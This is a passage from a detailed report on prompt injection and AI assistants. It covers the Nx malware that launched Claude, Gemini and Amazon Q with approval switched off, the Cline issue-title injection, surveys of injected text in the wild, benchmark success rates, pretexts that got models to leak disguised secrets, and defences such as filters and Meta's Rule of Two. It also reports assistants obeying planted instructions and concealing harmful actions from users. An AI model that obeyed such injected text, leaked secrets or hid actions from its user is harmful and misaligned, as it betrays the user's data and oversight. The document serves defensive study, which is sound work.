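Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a small test of the setting that August. With the mode off, the server returned an outsider's issue in full. With it on, the server returned the same error for that issue and for one by someone the tester believed had push access. The tester's token lacked permission to look up either writer's access, so the test shows that the server withholds text when it can't check the writer's access, but not that it can tell a trusted writer from an outsider.

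Lockdown mode also had a flaw. On a server shared by several people, it kept using the first person's credentials to check access for everyone. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that this could give wrong answers for the others and let an outsider's text through to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* recommends updating to version 1.1.2, which fixes the flaw.

GitHub lets users decide how much access to give an assistant. In its instructions for version 1.4.0 of the server, published in June, GitHub (2026) recommends granting only necessary permissions and using different tokens for different projects. The server also has a read-only mode, which would have prevented Claude from opening the pull request. But the default tools still include those for repositories, issues and pull requests. A developer who connects an assistant with a token that gives access to everything and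 keeps the default settings therefore gives it all the tools used in the demonstration.

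## Use by real attackers: the Nx packages and Cline

Researchers staged all the thefts described so far, and neither Microsoft nor Cato knows of a customer harmed through the Copilot flaws. Two other incidents involved real attackers. In August 2025, malware in Nx, a popular programming tool, ran the AI assistants on developers' machines to search for secrets. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant, using a stolen credential probably obtained through an AI model that read strangers' bug reports.

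### Malware that ran the developer's own assistant

Nx helps JavaScript developers build and test their projects. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads from npm, a public registry of software packages, at 4.6 million a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published eight malicious versions of the main Nx package to npm.

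To do this, the attackers needed the Nx team's publishing token, which they stole without using an AI model. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the team's own account, that the attackers began with a pull request whose title contained commands. An automated GitHub job meant to check the title ran the commands instead. This gave the attackers enough access to run the publishing job with their own script, which copied the token.

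The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys. It also looked for three command-line assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. These normally ask for approval before some actions, so the malware started them with the options that turn approval off. Its prompt told the assistant to search the disk for certain kinds of file and write a list of their locations, which the malware used to choose more files to steal.

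Finally, the malware created a public repository in the developer's GitHub account and uploaded everything to it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up a server that investigators could trace. Anyone could read the repository, as with the pull request in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

According to CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), the malicious versions of the main package were on npm from 6:32 pm to 10:44 pm Eastern time. But GitGuardian (2025) found secrets appearing in new repositories over a 15-hour period, which suggests that developers kept using copies they had already downloaded.

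GitGuardian and Wiz are both security firms that analysed the leaked data. Their totals differ, probably because they captured different sets of repositories.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing a secret |
| Distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an assistant installed | About 50% | 33% |
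| Success of the assistants | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the list (26%) |
| Private repositories exposed later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The last row covers a second attack. From 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, and GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. GitHub had removed the first set of repositories by then, but removing a repository doesn't cancel the tokens leaked in it. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. It contacted over 50 large organisations, and most said they hadn't known they were affected.

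### How much the assistants added

Almost all of this damage came from the part of the malware that did not use AI assistants. The tokens that gave access to the private repositories were in places that a script could check. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 extra files that the assistants helped locate, and no sign that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency.

Wiz's sample covered more than a thousand of the 1,700 victims. If the others lost secrets at the same rate, the assistants would have found fewer than 200 secrets, less than a tenth of the total. Some of those were keys to cloud services, and even a few such keys can be very valuable. But a script that searched for common file names would have found some of the same secrets, so even this estimate of the assistants' contribution may be too high.

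GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused to help, and some replied that they would not run what looked like a search for credentials. Wiz's figures show that refusals only partly explain the low yield. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, Amazon Q behaved similarly because it used Claude models, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini could read only the developer's working folder by default. Other assistants had run out of credit or had no valid login. In many cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

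The prompts were also poor. The attackers published versions with three different prompts in about two hours. One had the assistant search for file names typical of wallets and keys, which doesn't require AI. Another told the assistant it was doing an authorised security test, wording that Wiz links to more refusals. The third asked for configuration files.

In all three prompts, the attackers asked the assistant to locate files, but not to read them and pick out the valuable parts. EchoLeak depended on that ability, so the Nx figures are weak evidence of how much an assistant could find if an attacker told it to use its judgement. They also come from August 2025 models. An attacker might still have reasons to use an assistant for a simple search. Wiz mentions flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection, but also more ways for the malware to fail.

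### Borrowing an assistant after a break-in

The attacker behind the Nx malware was already running code on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions, and used the assistant only for its ability to search. This was not indirect prompt injection. Nor was the assistant a confused deputy, because it had no more authority than the attacker, who could open the same files.

As in SearchLeak, the prompt reached the model as the user's own request, so the model could refuse only if the request itself looked harmful. But Gemini's folder limit worked no matter how harmless the request looked.

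Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, had demonstrated a more ambitious version of this idea a year earlier, in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Its title, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, comes from "living off the land", the practice of attacking a system with tools that are already on it. According to Zenity's abstract, a hacker who has already broken in can use Copilot to search for sensitive data, have it neatly arranged and get it out without generating logs.

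An intruder with an employee's account can already read that employee's mail, but may have to sort through years of messages about unfamiliar people and projects. Bargury's tool, LOLCopilot, used Copilot to find the victim's closest collaborators, important documents and password-reset emails, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. For each collaborator, it then looked up the latest exchange with the victim and had Copilot write a phishing message that continued that exchange in the victim's style.

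Press reports tended to blur the difference between injection and the use of Copilot from an already compromised account. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) describes LOLCopilot as an attack that can gain access to internal emails, although the intruder must have that access before using it. Bargury also demonstrated injection in the same talk. In one case, Copilot searched for sensitive data, analysed it and sent it out through Bing search results. Zenity Labs lists the injection demonstrations separately from the post-compromise ones.

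The Nx attackers asked the assistant for a list of files, which is much less than Bargury had shown an assistant can do. He had used Copilot to work out who mattered to the victim and to imitate the victim's writing.

### Cline: a bug report and a stolen publishing token

The Cline incident probably did begin with injected text. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted new issues on their GitHub repository. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine handling it.

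The job also copied each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger's words appeared among the developers' instructions with no tag marking them as outside material. The security researcher Adnan Khan tested this on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and said Claude needed to install a helper program before continuing. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

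The sorting job could not change Cline's code or publish a release. But jobs in a GitHub repository can share a cache of files to avoid downloading them repeatedly. Cline's nightly release job used this cache and had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who could run code in the sorting job could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them that night, and take the credentials.

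Khan's timeline and Rizwan's account together give this sequence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no reply, then or after three more attempts |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
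| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline releases a clean version about eight hours later |

Neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies the issue that the thief used. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the intruder came in through the sorting job, though he calls it "the most obvious path". His main evidence is that the failed release jobs showed a distinctive sign of a cache-altering tool he had published himself. This is stronger evidence that someone tampered with the cache than of how the tampering began. Injection is still by far the most likely explanation, because Cline had left that route open to anyone for seven weeks and researchers had already published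 the general technique.

The unauthorised release did little harm. It contained the same program as the previous version, plus a command to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Rizwan reports that no one accessed user data and that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

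Cline was lucky in what the intruder chose to publish, because a hostile release could have run malware like that in the Nx packages on each of those machines. Anyone holding the nightly job's credentials could also have published the main editor extension, for which Cline had announced 5 million installs. Cline had replaced those credentials on 9 February, but they had been exposed since December.

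The Nx attackers also began with a title, which a script ran as a command, and programmers have long known how to prevent that. At Cline, the title went to a model that was supposed to read it and could also run commands. Rizwan concludes that this in effect let every GitHub user run commands. Cline removed the job and says any future version will be able to read text but not run commands.

In the Cline attack, the intruder used prompt injection to get in through Claude. Ordinary code took the credentials, so the intruder did not need Claude to search or summarise anything. The Nx attackers used an assistant to search, but without injection. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, neither attack combined injection with an assistant's ability to search.

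### Surveys of websites and GitHub

Three surveys published in 2026 looked for injected text that people had placed where AI systems might read it.

| Survey | Material searched | Confirmed instructions to AI systems | Hostile cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly web archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total published | "A small number" aimed at data theft |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two server-scanning services | 15,387 | 13 aimed at data theft |
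| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 2,281 | 43 attacks of any kind |

Google and Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*) each searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of Google's early matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection, so Google used Gemini to sort the matches and people to check the results. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, grouped similar matches for review by hand, and confirmed about half of the 31,206 matches.

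The share that counts as malicious depends heavily on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class requests for garbage output as "offensive", and these make up 55% of their confirmed cases. A typical one tells the model to return random numbers, which might spoil a summary but doesn't steal anything. Many other instructions tell AI systems not to reuse a page or try to expose automated visitors. Only 13 cases, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to extract information. Nine of those asked for the model's standing instructions, and four asked for secrets.

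Google's example of attempted theft was a website author's experiment. Google found little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it is hard to know how much that matters without the underlying numbers.

Attacks on GitHub were equally rare but more purposeful. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of Radware looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an AI system. Two AI models screened the text, and the researchers checked every remaining case. Two thirds of the confirmed cases were notes that projects had left for their own AI agents. The researchers found 43 attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that a project uses to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. About one in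 five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied that project's setup.

One of these attacks appeared in July 2026 on the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. It looked to visitors like an ordinary bug report, but it contained a hidden comment instructing the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy its GitHub access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might reveal it. The attacker was trying what researchers had demonstrated, on a live project with a real credential. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models, one small model followed the instructions in 19% of them and the other models followed none.

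A low rate per page or issue is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker chooses where to place the text. A single well-aimed issue could have compromised Cline.

Each search method also has gaps. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages, and would not have caught the Gemini calendar attack, which read like a normal request. When Nakibly and Babo tried this method on a month of GitHub text, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, mostly coincidences or people discussing injection. Their search for hidden text would have missed a visible issue title like the one Khan tested on Cline, or the issue in the Invariant Labs demonstration. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues add that a website could show its injected text only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page.

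No comparable survey of email appears to exist. Researchers can download a public web archive but not other people's mailboxes, so only companies that run or filter mail could easily carry one out. This is a serious gap because EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak all began with an email. An attacker who used an email to steal one line from a mailbox would also leave no public evidence, unlike the Nx and Cline attackers, who left repositories full of secrets and an unexpected release.

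## How often assistants obey injected text

Surveys of web pages and GitHub can measure how often people plant injected text, but not how often it works. For a theft to succeed, the assistant has to retrieve the text, obey it, and send the data out through an open channel. The chance of a leak is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

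Suppose a stranger emails 1,000 employees. To use invented numbers, one assistant in five retrieves the email, one in fifty of those obeys the instructions in it, and the outbound channel works half the time. The chance of a leak is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.002 per email, so the stranger can expect two leaks. Halving any one of the probabilities halves that number.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant carries out the injected instruction. In most experiments they put the injected text directly into the model's input, so the rate doesn't measure how often the assistant would retrieve that text.

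### Reaching the context window

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured retrieval separately. They used 11 public document collections on subjects such as finance and medicine, ranging in size from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one hostile document and checked whether it appeared among the top five search results.

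A hostile document that contained only an instruction was never retrieved. A program then chose a few words to put in front of the instruction, to move the document's vector closer to the question's. With five to ten added tokens, the document reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. Harder collections needed about 15 tokens, which typically brought the rate above 80%. Finding the words cost as little as $0.21 per question.

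The result for bare instructions doesn't mean that an attacker needs such a program. The instruction in that test, to answer "Yes" to everything, has no subject matter and so resembles no ordinary question. The EchoLeak email surrounded its instructions with a guide to leave of absence, and the Harbour Street email named the street. Some attacks hardly depend on similarity. Retrieval was almost certain when the ShadowLeak user asked for the day's emails, and when Claude read the open issues on a repository at its user's request.

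Chang and colleagues' attack succeeded less often when the collection already contained many good answers, but the collection's size made no visible difference. In the Harbour Street example, the stranger's email scored 0.94 and took second place. If the mailbox had held five genuine emails scoring 0.95 or more, an application that keeps only the top five would have dropped the stranger's. In experiments on one large collection, the genuine document in fifth place had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack worked and 0.82 when it failed.

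The attacker also has to guess the question and know something about the embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Words chosen for one small Qwen model got the document retrieved for only 10% of questions when the target used an OpenAI embedding model. Words chosen for the OpenAI model worked better on other models, averaging 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine vector search with keyword search or that re-sort the results with a second model. They say either could weaken the attack, so their near-perfect rates may not apply to a commercial assistant that does both.

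They also ran some attacks from start to finish, using emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. For each of ten questions about one employee's mail, they planted an email that told the assistant to run a program and send out SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024.

The search retrieved the planted email every time. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in 2% to 4% of trials, while a team of GPT-4o agents that divided the work ran it in up to 80%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent. But they had also adapted the injected text for the team, so dividing the work may not explain the whole difference.

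### Obeying the text and leaking the data

Other experiments start with the injected text already in place. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a tool for fetching web pages and a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha". They asked it to summarise a blog post with instructions hidden in white text. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached their server, so the success rate measures whether the agent both obeyed the instructions and leaked the secret.

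The researchers tried 1,068 versions of the hidden text once each on 28 models. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Released | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 10.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 1.0% |
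| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 0.0% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. The 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 leaked in 0.1% of attempts and the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 in 6.0%, but the larger Qwen3 model leaked more than three times as often as the smaller. Rall and colleagues attribute the low leak rates of OpenAI's models to training them to prioritise developer and user instructions over text from tools.

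The zero scores may overstate how well the models resist injected text. Several of the most effective templates had been public since 2023, so developers had time to train against them. Some of the smallest models may also have failed to leak the secret because they couldn't carry out the steps.

*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret it had been instructed to protect. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten plainly worded kinds of injection. When the researchers reworded the request to make sending the secret look like a routine technical part of the job, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of trials. Two of the eight wordings worked every time. Rewording raised the rate sharply in every other model except Mistral 7B,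 which had already leaked in 26% of trials with the plain wordings.

The 40% average applies to the particular wordings the researchers chose. Five paraphrases of one effective wording had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had a 96% chance of at least one success. But when the researchers invented thirteen new pretexts, none worked in 130 trials. Varying a pretext that already works therefore seems much easier than finding a new one.

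These experiments allowed the data to leave once the model had obeyed, but a real product may block it. That may be one reason ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in the 48 trials mentioned earlier, although its true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%. Those trials covered only leaks in ChatGPT's replies, not through connectors.

### Why wording matters so much

Ye and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to what they call role confusion. A model works out who is speaking partly from how the text sounds, so text in a web page that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority. The researchers used their classifiers to find this confusion inside the models, then tested whether it predicts the models' behaviour.

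Researchers wrote 212 framings for a single command to send out a file. They hid the framed command in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. Before the agent acted, classifiers measured how strongly the model represented the command as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the weakest representation and 70% in the group with the strongest.

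The command was always the same, so its content can't explain the difference. The relationship held even among framings with the same claimed source, which makes it less likely that the framings made the agent more compliant without changing who seemed to be speaking.

Another experiment tested the effect of style more directly, using requests for harmful material in an ordinary chat. The researchers added passages that imitated the style of a more trusted role, then had another model rewrite each passage to remove the style but keep the argument. With the style removed, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Passages with absurd arguments worked about as well as passages with plausible ones, so compliance doesn't seem to have depended on how good the arguments were.

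Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising a resemblance to attacks they met in training, which protects them only until someone finds a new wording. Recognising that the text came from a web page would protect them whatever the wording. GPT-4o's behaviour in *The Framing Gap* fits this conclusion. When the researchers removed its instruction to keep the secret confidential, the leak rate for reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between identical runs. The model had evidently not been checking the request against that instruction.

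Role confusion may not explain all such failures, though. The effective wordings in *The Framing Gap* resembled technical requirements more than messages from a user. A model could correctly identify a web page as the source of a requirement and still treat the requirement as part of its task, in which case better recognition of the source would not by itself prevent the mistake.

### Rates for recent models

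The largest set of public results comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

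Each participant chose one of 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking its user's email, and wrote the text of one message, file or web page that the assistant would read. To count as a success, the text had to make the model carry out a particular harmful action and usually also conceal it from the user. A program checked whether the model had carried out the action, and a language model judged whether the reply showed any sign of it. Some of the actions were thefts. Another was to mark an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

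Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, unlike a stranger sending an email. However, the rates average experts with beginners and count every trial run. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A practised attacker with the same information could well do better than the average.

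Gray Swan has repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

Developers also publish rates in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports that a single attack attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

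| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Anthropic developed this test with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The outside partners make the test more credible, but Anthropic published the comparison, and its own models did best in it. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, so they can train later models against similar attacks.

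OpenAI also reports large gains. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, puts Astra's resistance to indirect injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 3.77% rate matches the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may do worse against attackers that use different methods.

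Agents that operate a web browser have had much higher rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its headline figure from the system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. "Solved" is too strong, because if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

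### What happens after 200 attempts

Even with a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who tries many times can have a good chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability of at least one success is therefore about 63%. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, this probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

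Real attempts are often not independent. The table compares the formula with Anthropic's published results for its own models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
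|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is roughly right for a few attempts but much too high for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeating an attack on a difficult one achieves little. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario will almost certainly succeed if it is the vulnerable one, but can't succeed in any of the others. The overall chance of success is therefore about 10%, rather than the 63% the formula gives.

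If the attacker instead tries each of 200 randomly chosen scenarios once, the chance rises back to 63%. Emailing 200 employees once each is closer to this situation than emailing one employee 200 times. But if the employees all use the same assistant and receive the same email, their results are linked in another way, because the wording will probably fail for nearly everyone if the model detects it and may work on many of them if it doesn't. The average number of leaks would still be one, but the attacker would more often get either none or several.

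An attacker who uses each failure to improve the wording can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could do this because they saw the model's replies. A real attacker may see only whether the stolen data arrives, and each failed email gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

### One model, several rates

The calculation also shows why comparing published figures directly is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 3.77% in OpenAI's, but Anthropic's figure is for 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rate would be about 1.5% per attempt, which is lower than OpenAI's figure. Rates for the other models in the table below also differ widely from test to test.

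| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Blog post with hidden text (Rall and colleagues) | Each version, tried once | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Web page with a fake user command (Ye and colleagues) | 100 attempts | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test developed with Gray Swan | One attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | One attempt | 31.5% |
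| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | One attempt | 0.5% |

Some of these differences come from the task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attackers usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Others come from the attacks, which may be old and public, written by people for money, or generated by a program that adjusts to the model. Studies also define success differently. Rall and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a secret reached a server, while the competition accepted other harmful actions but usually required concealment.

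The ranking of the models can also differ between sources. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was slightly easier to attack than the smaller Terra and Luna, which had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%, but Anthropic's card describes the other GPT-5.6 models as less robust than Sol.

Tests on complete agent platforms produce some of the highest rates. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, whose agents run continuously on a user's computer with access to files and accounts. They planted marked credentials on copies of each platform and checked whether these turned up anywhere they shouldn't, including outgoing messages and log files. Between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and platform. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw but 22% on a version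 with more security and fewer features, while the rate for Opus 4.6 stayed near 22% on all three platforms. Injection was one of four kinds of attack, and another involved malicious add-ons, so these results don't contradict a low rate for injection alone. They show that a resistant model may be running on a platform that leaks in other ways.

Comparisons are most useful when the same people run the same attacks on several models in the same way. By that standard, the fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is good evidence of progress, but the difference between Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% is not evidence that either model is safer.

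### What training and filters do

Training changes how likely a model is to obey injected text. A developer exposes the model to injections and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI automates this by using GPT-Red to attack the model. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for the attacks it found. GPT-Red produces far more examples than people could write, but the model being trained to resist still learns from particular attacks.

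*The Framing Gap* tested how well such learning carries over, using SecAlign, a published method for training models against injection. On a standard injection of the kind SecAlign targets, the ordinary Llama model obeyed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign version in none. On the reworded requests for a secret, the SecAlign version leaked in 32.5% of trials and the ordinary model in 21.2%, but results varied too much between runs to show that either was safer. SecAlign's developers had not designed it for agents that use tools, so this was a demanding test. But assistants connected to email do use tools, and attackers have no reason to keep to the kinds of injection the developers expected.

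A detection filter is a separate program, often another language model, that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection, without changing the assistant's own model. Because the filter doesn't have to do the user's task, it can detect injections that the assistant misses. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials with reworded requests when it acted as the assistant. When its only job was to check pages for instructions to disclose a secret, it flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones.

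The researchers describe that result as an upper limit because they had told the filter which behaviour to look for. Microsoft's filter, for example, missed the EchoLeak email. A filter also has to avoid blocking too much ordinary text. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack in every 3.3 million GitHub items. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack, and people would soon stop reading the warnings.

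Filters can also check outgoing data. *The Framing Gap* tested one that searched whatever the agent sent for the exact secret. It reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%, because the attacks had the model disguise the secret. An improved version blocked every disguise it was built to recognise, but 33.3% of attacks using other disguises still succeeded.

Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8's browser agent cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, which suggests that training and filters work better together than apart. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 much less in a graphical interface, where an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% without them.

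*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as Dziemian and colleagues summarise it, found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even if no successful attacks on it had been reported. Developers have largely accepted this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker is still a meaningful risk, and that Anthropic also hires experts to attack its models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which marks outside text so the model can recognise it more easily.

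OpenAI has retired its older tests of injection through connectors because recent models nearly always pass them. Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round of the Gray Swan competition because a fixed set of attacks soon measures only how well models resist older wording.

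## Removing a capability: limits on reading, access and sending

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey injected text. Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey, and leave the assistant without some capability that the attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, turns this idea into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

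- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or accepting an invitation. A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

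Meta drew on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Property C is broader than the trifecta's "external communication" because it also covers harmful actions that reveal nothing to the attacker, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read.

The rule appeals to security researchers because ordinary code can enforce it. If an application has no tool for sending mail, no wording in an email can make the model send any. mbgsec's security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the growing popularity of "hard boundaries" and complained that AI companies had claimed only months earlier that prompt injection could be fixed.

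### A mail assistant in three versions

Meta's main example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. A spam email instructs it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to stop this, each removing one property. The table adds what the user would lose with each.

| Property removed | What changes | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
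|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from senders the user trusts | The attacker's email never enters the context window | Help with mail from anyone new, such as a customer's first enquiry |
| B: private access | The assistant works in a test environment without real mail | There is nothing worth stealing | Answers about the user's own mail |
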